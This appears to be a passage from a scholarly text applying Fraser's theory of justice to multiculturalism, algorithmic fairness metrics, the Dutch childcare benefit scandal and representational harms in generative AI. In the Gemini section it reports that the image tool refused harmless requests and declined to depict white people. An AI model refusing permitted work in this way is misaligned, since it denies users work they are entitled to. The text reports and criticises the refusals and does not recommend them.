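Banting and Kymlicka set out three reasons critics give for expecting multiculturalism to erode redistribution. The first, from Gitlin, is that activists spend their energy on recognition instead. The second is that people willingly pay taxes to help those they see as like themselves, and multiculturalism draws attention to differences. The third is that a focus on culture may lead people to misdiagnose what minorities need. A poor Pakistani family in Britain may want respect for its religion, but it also needs decent housing and well-paid jobs, and to get them it needs allies among poor people of every background.

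Each reason has a plausible reply. Governments excluded and forcibly assimilated minorities long before multiculturalism, so there may have been little solidarity to lose, and recognition may help build some. And people who learn to notice one injustice don't necessarily stop noticing others. The critics had cited no study that tested the connection, so Keith Banting, a Canadian political scientist, and Will Kymlicka carried out their own. They published it in several versions from 2003 and collected related studies in their book *Multiculturalism and the Welfare State* (2006).

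Banting (2005), in *Canada as Counter-Narrative*, describes the method. They took 21 rich democracies and checked which of eight policies each had adopted towards immigrants:

1. an official affirmation of multiculturalism;
2. a multicultural school curriculum;
3. a duty on public media to include minorities;
4. exemptions from dress codes and similar rules;
5. dual citizenship;
6. funding for ethnic organisations;
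7. funding for bilingual or mother-tongue teaching;
8. affirmative action for disadvantaged immigrants.

Countries with six or more policies counted as strong, those with two or fewer as weak, and the rest as modest. The study compared changes over the 1980s and 1990s because critics predicted a decline rather than a low starting point. It measured social spending as a share of national income and how far taxes and benefits reduced inequality.

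| Multiculturalism policies | Countries | Average change in social spending, 1980–1998 | Average change in redistribution, early 1980s to late 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Australia, Canada | +46.4% | +15.3% |
| Modest | Belgium, Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States | +8.6% | −2.1% |
| Weak | 13 others, including France, Germany, Italy and Japan | +31.8% | +10.1% |

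If these policies eroded the welfare state, the strong group should have done worst, but it did best. This doesn't show that multiculturalism helps, though, since the modest group did worse than the weak one. The strong group also contains only two countries, and *Multiculturalism and Welfare* (Banting and Kymlicka, 2003) reports quite different increases in redistribution for them, 23 per cent in Canada and 7.5 per cent in Australia. In the modest group, spending rose by 35.7 per cent in the United Kingdom and 11.2 per cent in the United States, so the average for the others must have been close to zero. Sweden, Belgium and the Netherlands already had large welfare states in 1980 and so had less room to grow.

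Banting reports that a further analysis also found no statistically significant negative relationship after controlling for earlier spending, the age of the population, unemployment and the strength of political parties. Rodney Hero and Robert Preuhs found the same when they compared American states. The cross-national test covers so few countries that it could easily miss a small effect, but it is good evidence against the large, general effect that critics had feared.

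### Immigration is a separate question

People often confuse the effect of these policies with the effect of immigration itself. Banting reports that countries with many foreign-born residents had no more trouble than others expanding social spending between 1970 and 1998, but that spending grew more slowly where the foreign-born share rose quickly. Soroka, Johnston and colleagues pursued the question in *Migration and Welfare State Spending* (2013), and their 2016 version, with data up to 2007, again linked rising immigration to smaller increases in spending. The link ran mainly through women's employment, and the most affected programmes were those that politicians can most easily accuse of inviting abuse.

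Evidence about public attitudes is less clear. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis*, gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. About a quarter of the teams' 1,253 estimates were negative and statistically significant, 17 per cent were positive and significant, and the rest were not significant. Choices about method can evidently lead to either answer, which is a reason to distrust any single study of this kind, including one that finds no loss of support.

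Canada has also become a less reassuring example. *The Progressive's Dilemma* reports that taxes and transfers there offset the whole rise in market inequality until 1995, but not its further growth afterwards. Multiculturalism is an unlikely cause, because it had been federal policy since 1971. But the change shows that a country can keep its recognition policies while its redistribution weakens, which is the combination Fraser worries about. Kymlicka (2015), in *Solidarity in diverse societies*, also warns against a "neoliberal multiculturalism" that includes minorities without solidarity and a "welfare chauvinism" that reserves solidarity for the native-born.

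### What the tests leave open

The cross-country studies provide evidence about erosion but little about displacement, because a government can adopt all eight policies without any mass movement, and years of campaigning for recognition may not change a single law. Social spending is also a poor measure of the economic policies Fraser criticises. It usually rises when factories close, because more people claim benefits, and it doesn't measure weaker unions or bank deregulation. A country could therefore score well on Banting and Kymlicka's spending measure while adopting the economic policies of progressive neoliberalism.

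An experiment by English and Kalla (2021), *Racial Equality Frames and Public Policy Support*, comes closer to the choices campaigners face. They described the same progressive policies to Americans in different ways. Arguments about racial justice tended to reduce support, and arguments about class were generally the most effective. So a campaign may lose votes by presenting an economic policy as a remedy for racism, even though the policy would help the same people however it was described. But the experiment tested only short messages, and a movement working over decades can change what voters find persuasive.

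To test for displacement, researchers would have to follow the same unions and feminist organisations over time and record what they demanded, what they spent their money and staff time on, and what they won. If economic demands disappeared from their programmes while cultural ones multiplied, Fraser would be right about the direction of change, though researchers would still have to rule out the other causes she lists. Brenner would be right if the organisations kept making economic demands but continued to lose.

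## Judging an algorithm that decides who gets what

Many decisions about who gets what never become the subject of a campaign, because an organisation makes them one applicant at a time. Banks, employers and welfare offices often use predictive algorithms for these decisions. Engineers fit such an algorithm to records of past cases so that it can estimate something about a new applicant, such as how likely she is to repay a loan. AI fairness researchers use the term *allocative harm* for an unfair division of goods or opportunities that results from these decisions, and distinguish it from *representational harm*, which comes from how a system depicts groups.

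One can examine an algorithm that decides who gets what as Fraser examines any other practice, for its effects on people's resources and social standing. Fairness research has been narrower, mostly studying how a system's decisions and errors are distributed across groups.

### What the metrics measure

Suppose a bank has 90 loans to offer and 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. If they got a loan, 60 applicants from A and 30 from B would repay it.

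*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) gives formulas for two common tests of fairness. In these formulas, D = 1 means that the bank approves a loan applicant, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group. P is probability, and the vertical bar means "given that".

*Equal approval rates*, or statistical parity, means that the bank approves the same share of each group:

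P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

*Equal true positive rates*, or equality of opportunity, concerns only the applicants who would repay. They must have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

With a perfect predictor, the bank approves the 60 people in A and the 30 in B who would repay, and nobody defaults. The true positive rate is 100 per cent in both groups, but the approval rates are 60 per cent in A and 30 per cent in B.

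To equalise the approval rates, the bank has to approve 45 people in each group. In A it turns away 15 people who would have repaid. In B it approves all 30 people who would repay and another 15 who default, a third of its approvals there. The true positive rate is still 100 per cent in B but falls to 75 per cent in A.

The conflict remains even when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose that in both groups the bank approves a share *t* of the people who would repay and a share *f* of those who would not. Its approval rate is then 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* in A and 0.3*t* + 0.7*f* in B, a difference of 0.3(*t* − *f*). The difference disappears only if *t* equals *f*, which means the bank approves people at the same rate whether or not they would repay. A lottery would achieve that, but on average about 50 of the 90 loans would go to people who default.

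Real predictors make mistakes, so it also matters whether approved borrowers in both groups are equally likely to repay. If the bank had no limit of 90 loans and approved 80 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not in each group, 48 of the 56 approved borrowers in A would repay (86 per cent), compared with 24 of 38 in B (63 per cent). Green (2022) explains in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that no algorithm can equalise its error rates and also make its predictions equally reliable for both groups, unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same underlying rate.

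Researchers discovered this during a dispute over COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica studied defendants in one Florida county who had gone two years without being arrested. Among them, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been rated "high risk". The company behind COMPAS answered that a high rating meant about the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both findings were correct because they concerned different kinds of fairness.

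### Three ways to lend the money

A metric can describe the bank's options but can't determine which one the bank should choose. Fraser's framework suggests asking what each option does to people's resources, what it does to their standing, and whether it changes whatever makes group B less able to repay. The loans also have to matter for participatory parity, which is people's ability to deal with one another as peers. Missing out on a boat loan hardly affects that, so we can assume these loans are for homes and small businesses.

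| | Approve everyone who would repay | Approve 45 people in each group | Change loan terms or incomes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 60 people in A and 30 in B gain, and nobody defaults | 15 people in A lose loans they would have repaid; 15 in B take on debts they cannot pay | If 30 more people in B can repay, each group gets 45 loans and nobody defaults |
| Standing | The same rule for everyone, but the bank refuses 70 per cent of B | Equal approvals, but a third of B's borrowers default and none of A's | Equal approvals and no defaults; any stigma depends on who qualifies for the new terms |
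| Cause of the repayment gap | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed, at least in part |

The perfect predictor is hard to fault as a forecast, but it does not account for the causes of the repayment gap. If people in B struggle to repay because employers underpay them, the bank adds to their disadvantage by refusing them loans. Group A gets twice as many homes and businesses, and that wealth will help its children to borrow. People who hear that the bank refuses 70 per cent of B may also draw conclusions about the character of B's members.

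Forcing equal approvals is an affirmative remedy, and Fraser's warning that such remedies make their beneficiaries look deficient applies especially well here. Unlike the women who led Indian village councils under quotas, the 15 extra borrowers in B cannot prove their doubters wrong, because by assumption they will default. They may also lose their savings and their credit rating. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard 2020) distinguishes the measure, which is the thing a standard of this kind divides, from the rule for dividing it. Requiring equal approval rates makes approvals the measure and equality the rule. But an approval, like the resources Sen discussed, is valuable only for what a person can do with it.

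The case for equal approvals would be stronger if the predictor were flawed. A bank that has rarely lent to people in B has few records to learn from and may underrate many who would repay. Approving more of them would then give some good borrowers a chance and give the bank better data. But equal approval rates alone don't ensure that anyone gains. The bank could equalise the rates by approving only 30 people in each group, which would deny loans to 30 good borrowers in A and help nobody in B. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Hertweck and colleagues think it unreasonable to impose it on groups that reject it.

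The third option is to change the loan terms, since repayment depends on the loan as well as the borrower. A hairdresser with irregular earnings might default on a fixed monthly payment but manage one that falls when her income does. Suppose such terms enable 30 more people in B to repay, but no more in A. Each group then has 60 good borrowers. If the bank makes 45 loans in each group, drawing lots among the good borrowers, approval rates are equal, true positive rates are equal at 75 per cent, and nobody defaults. The bank still turns down 30 people who would have repaid, 15 in each group, so better terms don't remove the need for more money to lend, and somebody has to bear the cost of the easier terms.

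In practice, easier terms would also help some people in A, and the gap would shrink but not close. The bank could reserve the terms for B, but that would mark B as a group that can't manage ordinary loans. Fraser's advice to pay attention to the boundaries between groups favours offering the terms to anyone with irregular earnings. Easier terms also wouldn't change wages. Higher and steadier incomes would come closer to a transformative remedy, but no bank can bring them about alone.

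American law may also make the third option safer. Green notes that using a different threshold for each race would often violate the law against disparate treatment, which forbids treating people differently because of race. Banks (2026) warns that the Supreme Court now reads the Constitution's equal protection clause as requiring colour-blindness, which could invalidate laws that require, or merely permit, a response to unequal outcomes from AI. Loan terms for people with irregular earnings mention no group, but a court might still object if a legislature had adopted them to close a racial gap.

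### What happens when the money runs short

The size of the budget can matter as much as the algorithm. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) analyses agencies that rank people for scarce public goods, such as housing for homeless people. In its basic model, an agency sorts people into categories of need and serves the categories in order until nothing is left. The agency never discriminates between people in the same category, so everyone in the last category it reaches has an equal chance of being served.

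Suppose 100 people have greater need, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, and another 100 have lesser need, 20 from A and 80 from B. With 190 homes to allocate, the agency houses 98 per cent of A and 92 per cent of B. With 100 homes, it houses 80 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B. B's chance of getting a home falls from nearly the same as A's to a quarter of it, although the agency has changed neither its ranking nor its categories. Moon and Guha prove that under this kind of ranking the ratio between the groups' chances can grow without limit as resources become scarce. If the agency instead gave each category a fixed share of the homes, a cut would reduce both groups' chances in the same proportion, at least while every category had fewer homes than people who needed them.

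The ranking may still be right, because the people it puts first need homes more. But someone who audits only the algorithm could blame it for a disparity that a budget cut has made much worse, when the obvious remedy is more homes.

### Critics who find the metrics too narrow

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) argues that most fairness metrics express a "local" idea of distributive justice, because they cover only what a single algorithm gives to whom. Kasirzadeh imagines Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company has driven up rents. Her landlord evicts her so he can renovate and charge more. Under public pressure, the company arranges low-interest loans and uses an algorithm that satisfies equality of opportunity to allocate them. Mandy gets the maximum amount, and the company boasts that it has put social justice into practice.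 But she still can't afford to live there, and she will probably end up deeper in debt.

The argument draws on feminist political philosophy, mainly Iris Marion Young. Young called an injustice structural when many people and institutions, mostly acting within accepted rules, together expose large groups to domination or deprivation. She held that everyone who takes part in such a process shares responsibility for changing it. How much responsibility they have depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise. By this standard, the engineers who choose a metric for Mandy's loan should also ask whether the metric does anything about the rents.

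Kasirzadeh's argument resembles Fraser's distinction between correcting outcomes and changing structures, though Kasirzadeh doesn't use Fraser. It has less to do with Fraser's distinction between resources and standing, since Mandy's troubles are almost entirely economic. Fraser's framework would add the question of whether the lender's model counts single motherhood against Mandy. Kasirzadeh accepts that local fairness deserves attention but thinks it is largely irrelevant in a case like this. That seems too dismissive. If the algorithm approved childless men and refused mothers with the same finances, this would be a further injustice, which the lender could correct long before rents came down.

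Green makes a similar argument about courts. Past and present discrimination has left many Black Americans in conditions that make crime more likely, he says, so even a perfect predictor of reoffending would send a larger share of Black defendants to jail before trial. It would in effect punish them for the conditions in which others had placed them. He uses "formal" fairness for an approach that looks only at the decision itself, and proposes a "substantive" approach with three steps:

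1. Find out whether the disparity reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse.
2. Look for reforms on either side of the decision. Upstream, better schooling and affordable housing reduce crime and so reduce the disparity in risk. Downstream, a court can respond to high risk with support instead of jail.
3. Only then consider whether an algorithm would help. It might, for instance, speed up the clearing of old criminal records.

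In the bank example, raising incomes in group B would be an upstream reform. A downstream reform would make being refused a mortgage matter less, for example by providing good rented homes, so that people without a mortgage could live as well as those with one.

Green relies on the legal scholars Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin and on Elizabeth Anderson, the philosopher who commented on Fraser's Tanner Lectures. He doesn't cite Fraser, but he comes closer to her position than the other critics do. He sees that special treatment can stigmatise people and that uniform treatment can perpetuate their disadvantage, so he looks for reforms that avoid the choice, and names Gorz's nonreformist reforms as a model. His approach is less useful to a judge who must decide on bail today, because most upstream reforms take years and the judge needs some standard in the meantime.

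Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Reparation* that algorithms should favour people whom institutions have long held back. One of their examples is a recruitment tool that Amazon developed in 2014. The company removed applicants' gender from consideration but trained the tool on ten years of its own hiring, which had mostly favoured men. The tool then gave lower scores to applicants with degrees from women's colleges, and Amazon eventually dropped it. Davis and colleagues would take gender into account openly, giving extra weight to women, trans and non-binary applicants and adjusting for combinations of gender with race, age and disability. They think a company that can't do this shouldn't use machine learning to hire people.

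This proposal draws on the tradition of reparations for historical wrongs and on intersectionality, the study of how disadvantages such as race and gender combine. Fraser is not among its sources. In her terms, giving some applicants extra weight is an affirmative remedy, but Davis and colleagues expect it to have deeper effects as people get used to seeing women in senior technical posts. The proposal suits jobs better than loans because a job benefits anyone who can do it, while a loan harms a borrower who can't repay. Reparation for group B would therefore work better as grants or debt relief. The proposal also requires companies to record everyone's gender and race and decide who belongs in which category, which could reinforce the group distinctions that Fraser wants to weaken. Davis and Williams have since developed the idea into a book, *The Injustice of Fairness*.

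### A more modest role for metrics

Hertweck and colleagues reply that people have misunderstood the purpose of fairness metrics. A theory of distributive justice specifies how goods should be divided among individuals. No real system achieves that division exactly, and its errors may fall mainly on one group. The researchers argue that metrics are meant to test for this bias, not for justice as a whole.

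If every student in a class deserves a B and the teacher gives a C to all the members of one small group, the marks vary so little that the class as a whole looks fairly treated. Only a comparison of the groups reveals the bias. By contrast, a bank clerk who tosses a coin for each loan favours no group but refuses half of the people who could repay. To judge an algorithm, one therefore has to choose a theory of justice and then check both how far the results depart from it and whom the departures hurt.

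The right metric also depends on the theory of justice. If justice means that everybody has enough, one should compare the share of each group that reaches that threshold. Group averages can mislead, because a few very rich members can raise the average of a group in which 95 per cent of people are starving. Comparing shares could help to apply the part of Fraser's objective condition that concerns having enough, but somebody would first have to set the threshold, which she left open.

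The teacher example shows that a metric can provide evidence about standing as well as resources. It can expose a marking practice that devalues one group's work, even though it can't measure respect.

Hertweck and colleagues disagree with Kasirzadeh less than it seems. They say they strongly agree about the limits of metrics, and they use "structural injustice" more narrowly, for patterns that appear in a single system's data. Their approach also shows exactly where Fraser would disagree with the bank. If justice in lending means giving loans to the people who would repay them, the perfect predictor makes no errors, so there is nothing for a metric to detect. Someone who thinks the bank's 60 approvals in A and 30 in B are unjust has to reject that idea of justice, and her argument for doing so can't come from a metric.

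Recent work has mostly extended the criticism. *Four Bottomless Errors and the Collapse of Statistical Fairness* (2025) objects that researchers let mathematics define fairness instead of letting ethics determine how they use the mathematics. Narayanan's *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026) argues that discrimination is only one of many harms from automated decisions, and that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people.

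A few writers now use Fraser directly. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) finds all three of her dimensions of justice, including political representation, in questions of AI governance. Rudan, in *Che cosa resta del riconoscimento?*, rereads Fraser and Butler on recognition in an age of algorithms. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) applies participatory parity to systems that produce text and images.

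### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

In the Netherlands, a scoring model was only one part of a larger injustice. The state pays working parents a childcare benefit that covers most of the cost for the lowest earners. It pays parents in advance and reclaims the money if they turn out to have received too much. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk classification model to select applications for checking. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the officials who reviewed the high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores.

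The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority had also used nationality in its searches for organised fraud. In 2018 it still held records of a second nationality for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, though it didn't need them. The regulator judged all three practices unlawful and the first two discriminatory as well. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

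Many families came under suspicion without the model's involvement. Investigators also targeted whole childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of the parents who used them. However a case began, officials could reclaim a full year's benefit because a signature was missing or a parent hadn't paid her own small share of the costs. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that a parent had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, they refused her an affordable repayment plan.

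In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. It concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law and blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and tax officials. The government promised each victim €30,000 and resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims, and in 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism in the tax authority.

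These investigations relied on data protection law, human rights and administrative law, not on Fraser, so what follows is a new application of her steps to their findings.

Reclaiming the money was a form of maldistribution, while the nationality indicator was a form of misrecognition because it made distrust of foreigners part of an official procedure, whatever individual officials thought of them. The repayment plans involved both, since an official's judgement of a parent's honesty determined how much she had left to live on.

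Both harms kept parents from dealing with others as peers. A mother who owes €40,000 has little independence, and one who can't find out why she is under suspicion can't answer the charge. Unequal treatment is sometimes justified, as when a science panel discounts creationism. But the tax authority had no such justification for treating applicants differently by nationality, because nationality has no bearing on whether a parent paid for the childcare she claimed for.

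Suppose, though, that foreign parents really did make more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch. An accurate model would then give them higher scores, just as the bank's predictor approves fewer people in group B. The harm would depend on what officials did with the scores. They could have called the parents and helped them correct the form, which is the kind of downstream reform Green recommends. Instead, they often treated a mistake as a sign of fraud.

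Judging this case requires both of Fraser's dimensions, redistribution and recognition. Removing nationality from the model would not have saved a Dutch-born mother with a missing signature. Reclaiming only what parents had wrongly received would have spared most families from ruin, but officials would still have investigated foreigners more readily than others. A fairness metric could have missed much of this, because a model with equal error rates for Dutch and foreign parents would have passed, and the tax authority could have gone on ruining innocent families from both groups at the same rate.

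The €30,000 payments are an affirmative remedy. They compensate parents but leave low earners with large advances that they may have to repay. Dutch governments have planned a deeper change but have postponed it more than once. The state would pay childcare providers directly and cover nearly the whole cost for all working parents, so officials would have much less reason to reclaim money from parents or rank them by suspicion. Because the plan covers only working parents, it would keep the distinction between earners and everyone else that Fraser criticised in American welfare.

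Compensation has also had the side effect of requiring some parents whom officials had wrongly accused of making false claims to prove a claim again. Those who had lost more than €30,000 had to document their losses for the state, and many waited years for a decision. Some of the wrongly accused parents also could not vote for the parliament that had passed the benefit law, because they were not Dutch citizens.

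## Judging how AI systems depict social groups

An AI system can affect people's standing without deciding anything about them. When someone asks an image generator for "a photo of a surgeon", nobody gains or loses a job, but the program has to draw somebody, and most programs draw a man. Chatbots also describe religions and nationalities, and will speak as a member of almost any group.

In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and two colleagues proposed the terms "representational harm" for harmful depictions of social groups and "allocative harm" for unfair decisions about jobs or loans. Katzman, Wang and colleagues explain in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) that representational harm changes what people believe about a group, so it affects the standing of all its members, including those no system has depicted.

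This distinction is close to Fraser's but not identical. Misrecognition can occur without a depiction, as with the Dutch tax authority's nationality indicator. An unflattering depiction is misrecognition only if it helps keep people from dealing with others as peers.

Fairness researchers also tend to sort harms by type of software, linking lending programs to harms of allocation and image programs to harms of representation. This resembles substantive dualism, which Fraser rejected because it examines only the economic or only the cultural side of each practice. If a clinic's automated telephone line can't understand a caller's regional accent, she may lose an appointment, and she also learns that the clinic didn't have people like her in mind.

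### Three ways to find representational harm

In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Severin Engelmann and Daniel Susser distinguish three ways researchers look for representational harm. Image tagging, which Katzman and colleagues studied, provides early examples of each. Tagging software attaches words to photographs so that people can search for the photographs, or so that blind people can hear what they show.

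- *Unequal associations across groups.* Some taggers tend to attach words for professions to pictures of men and words for appearance to pictures of women. Each tag may be correct, so the pattern appears only in the totals.
- *Single demeaning outputs.* Google Photos once tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas". One such tag is enough, because racists have a long history of comparing Black people to apes.
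- *Omission.* A tagger may have a word for the Bible but none for the Quran, or may fail to apply "person" to someone in a hijab. It may also tag a march of suffragists "people", "walking" and "street", which is true but leaves out why the women were marching.

Katzman and colleagues add the harm of reification, which Fraser also warned about. Software that sorts faces into "man" and "woman" treats gender as fixed and visible, even if nobody complains about the results. Removing all gender tags would avoid this, but the software could then no longer tag the suffragists as women. The researchers think the intended use can at least partly settle such conflicts. A social network might drop any tag that could insult someone, while the makers of a tool for blind people might decide that leaving groups out is worse than an occasional wrong tag.

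They also group existing measurement methods into five kinds. For example, one searches for words already known to be offensive, and another changes a detail of a photograph, such as adding a wheelchair, to see whether the tags change. Each kind can reveal any of the harms, so no single measurement is definitive.

For text, the most detailed current taxonomy is by Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. They rely on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people do things by saying things. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, and the arrival of the salt is a further effect. Similarly, they separate what a chatbot's sentence does from its effect on the world, and define three harmful acts:

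- A *stereotyping* sentence treats a group's members as alike and unlike others, and makes some trait a sign of truly belonging. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine".
- A *demeaning* sentence sets a group apart and lowers it without defining who really belongs, as when someone calls bisexual people "messed up".
- An *erasing* sentence makes a social hierarchy look simpler than it is, for example by denying that bisexuality exists.

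All three count as representational harms because they entrench a harmful hierarchy, and Corvi and colleagues hold that this happens as soon as the system produces the sentence. By Fraser's standard, that is too early, because misrecognition has to be part of an institution or custom. An insult that one person reads in a private chat and deletes may hurt, but it hasn't yet become part of either. The same sentence in a homework program that a whole country's schools use is much more likely to count as misrecognition.

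Under the taxonomy, any claim that a group should get no special treatment also counts as erasure. Fraser would disagree, because equal treatment is sometimes what a group needs. The taxonomy covers only text and applies to one output at a time, so it can't reveal unequal associations like those in image tagging.

### Why accuracy is the wrong standard

Developers often respond to complaints about depictions by trying to make them more accurate. According to the philosophers of technology Engelmann and Susser, researchers usually collect survey answers or ratings from members of a group, train a model to reproduce them, and then measure how closely its outputs match. Engelmann and Susser argue that accuracy is the wrong goal, because a false depiction is unjust only if it undermines people's ability to take part as equals, and a true depiction can do that too. In their view, inaccuracy is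 a useful warning sign, but the actual fault is misrecognition. They raise three problems with making accuracy the goal.

The first is that accurate output can entrench a hierarchy. Their example comes from Safiya Noble, who reported in 2013 that an image search for "doctors" returned mostly men and a search for "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce. But they arguably also reinforced the association of women with the lower-paid, less prestigious job, which is a reason to show a more even mix. Engelmann and Susser acknowledge reasonable arguments on the other side, including users' need for reliable results, and think the public has to decide.

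Image generators often exaggerate such differences. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, cite figures showing that women are 87 per cent of American nurses and 22 per cent of surgeons. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, had six image models draw 15,000 pictures of hospital staff. Every nurse was a woman. Five of the models drew surgeons as men 92 to 100 per cent of the time, while the sixth, FLUX.1-dev, drew 77 per cent of them as women. That model's results also depended on the prompt's wording, with men in 67 per cent of the surgeon portraits requested as "corporate" and 5 per cent of those requested as "beautiful".

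Gupta and Brown tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image models that anyone can download, on 20 occupations. Women are 48 per cent of American scientists but were 1 to 18 per cent of the scientists in the pictures. In one version's pictures, 17 per cent of teachers were women, compared with 74 per cent in reality. The models did not improve steadily. Men were 77 per cent of the people in pictures from each of the two oldest versions, 81 per cent in those from the next and 70 per cent in those from the newest.

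In these cases, greater accuracy would also serve equality, since it would put some men among the nurses and many more women among the scientists. The two goals conflict only once the pictures no longer exaggerate, because 78 of every 100 surgeons shown would still be men. Anyone who wants to go further has to show that such pictures lower women's standing. Kay, Matuszek and Munson found in 2015 that altering the gender balance of image search results shifted people's estimates of women's share of an occupation by about 7 per cent on average. The effect is small and concerns beliefs about numbers, not respect. An even mix could also hide women's exclusion from surgery from people who might otherwise object to it. The search example shows that accuracy alone can't determine how the pictures should look, but Engelmann and Susser write "arguably" where they need evidence of the pictures' effects.

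Their second problem is who has the authority to decide what an accurate depiction of a group is. French Muslims, for example, disagreed about what the headscarf means. A company that asked religious leaders might get a different answer from one that surveyed young women. Many developers now consult the people their systems depict, which makes such choices more visible, but the company usually still decides whom to ask and whether the answers change anything.

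The third problem is that groups change and their members disagree about what they have in common. Migration and mixed families also blur the boundaries between groups. Training, however, needs a fixed target. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and developers combine their preferences into a single score, which averages out disagreement within a community. This can produce the simplified group identity that Fraser feared from identity politics.

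Engelmann and Susser can ask whether a depiction lowers a group's standing without assuming that the group is fixed. They need to know only how people treat those they see as members. An employer can discriminate against "Muslims" without any agreed account of what Muslims believe, and the people he turns away can object without one.

Even a just depiction leaves institutions as they are. For example, pictures of women as surgeons won't change a training schedule designed as if every surgeon had a wife at home.

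### The Gemini images

In February 2024 Google launched a feature that let users of its Gemini chatbot create images of people, and paused it about three weeks later. According to Gizmodo (2024), pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings outraged users, as did an apparent refusal to depict white people. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

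A senior vice president at Google gave the company's explanation in a blog post, Raghavan (2024), *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range makes no sense, and the model became so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

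The tuning is a useful test of whether departing from accuracy can improve equal standing. It probably did for football players, because the picture shows an invented person, so there is no fact to get wrong, and variety avoids treating one ethnicity as the normal one. The Nazi soldiers are different because the Nazi state wrote a racial hierarchy into law and persecuted people in its name. Showing Black people among its troops hides that hierarchy and casts some of those it degraded as perpetrators. Like the picture of the suffragists, it leaves out the injustice central to the scene.

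A picture of a Black Viking is also historically misleading, but it is hard to name anyone whose standing it lowers. Only the picture of the Nazi soldier is plausibly an injustice, which supports Engelmann and Susser's claim that inaccuracy is not what matters.

The refusals fail Fraser's requirement that a remedy must not create a new disparity. A service needs a reason to draw some groups on request and not others, and Google said it had never intended this, though the refusals probably did not keep any white person from dealing with others as a peer. The tuning was also an affirmative remedy, since it adjusted the pictures without changing whatever had made the earlier ones so uniform. Fraser expects such remedies to cause resentment, and resentment followed.

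Google promised to improve accuracy, which can mean faithfulness to the request, to history or to population statistics. Raghavan mentions the first two, saying that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one and that historical images should be correct. These two kinds of accuracy would have prevented the worst pictures, and they serve equal standing well. But neither determines whom to draw when someone asks only for a surgeon. Engelmann and Susser's first problem is a criticism of using population statistics to make that choice.

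### Language models that stand in for people

Some researchers and companies save money by surveying language models in place of people. They instruct a model to answer as, for example, a woman or a blind person. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested how well this works using 3,200 human participants and 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability or a combination of race and gender. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller ones that anyone could download.

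For each identity, the researchers collected answers from three sources: people who held it, people imitating someone who held it, and models told to answer as someone who held it. The questions covered what it is like to be a member of the group in America and opinions on political issues such as immigration. Most answers were free text, so the researchers used six measures of similarity to see whether the models' answers were more like those of members or imitators.

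The question about life in America gave 24 comparisons per identity, one for each pairing of measure and model. The models were significantly closer to the imitators in 23 of the 24 for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity, and the models were significantly closer to the imitators in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for white people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear in tasks such as rating whether a message was offensive.

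The models also flattened groups, giving answers that varied less than those of real members on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. Non-binary people described disagreements over pronouns and over who counts as non-binary, while the models, answering as non-binary people, mostly repeated that others ignore their pronouns.

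Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace both results to training. Online text rarely states who wrote it, so a sighted person may well have written a passage that mentions a blind person. Training also rewards a model for producing the most likely words, which favours the most common view in a group. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, rather than the label "Black man", often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants. Making its word choice more random turned its answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's. They ran the models in the summer of 2023, so the counts may not apply to today's much stronger systems.

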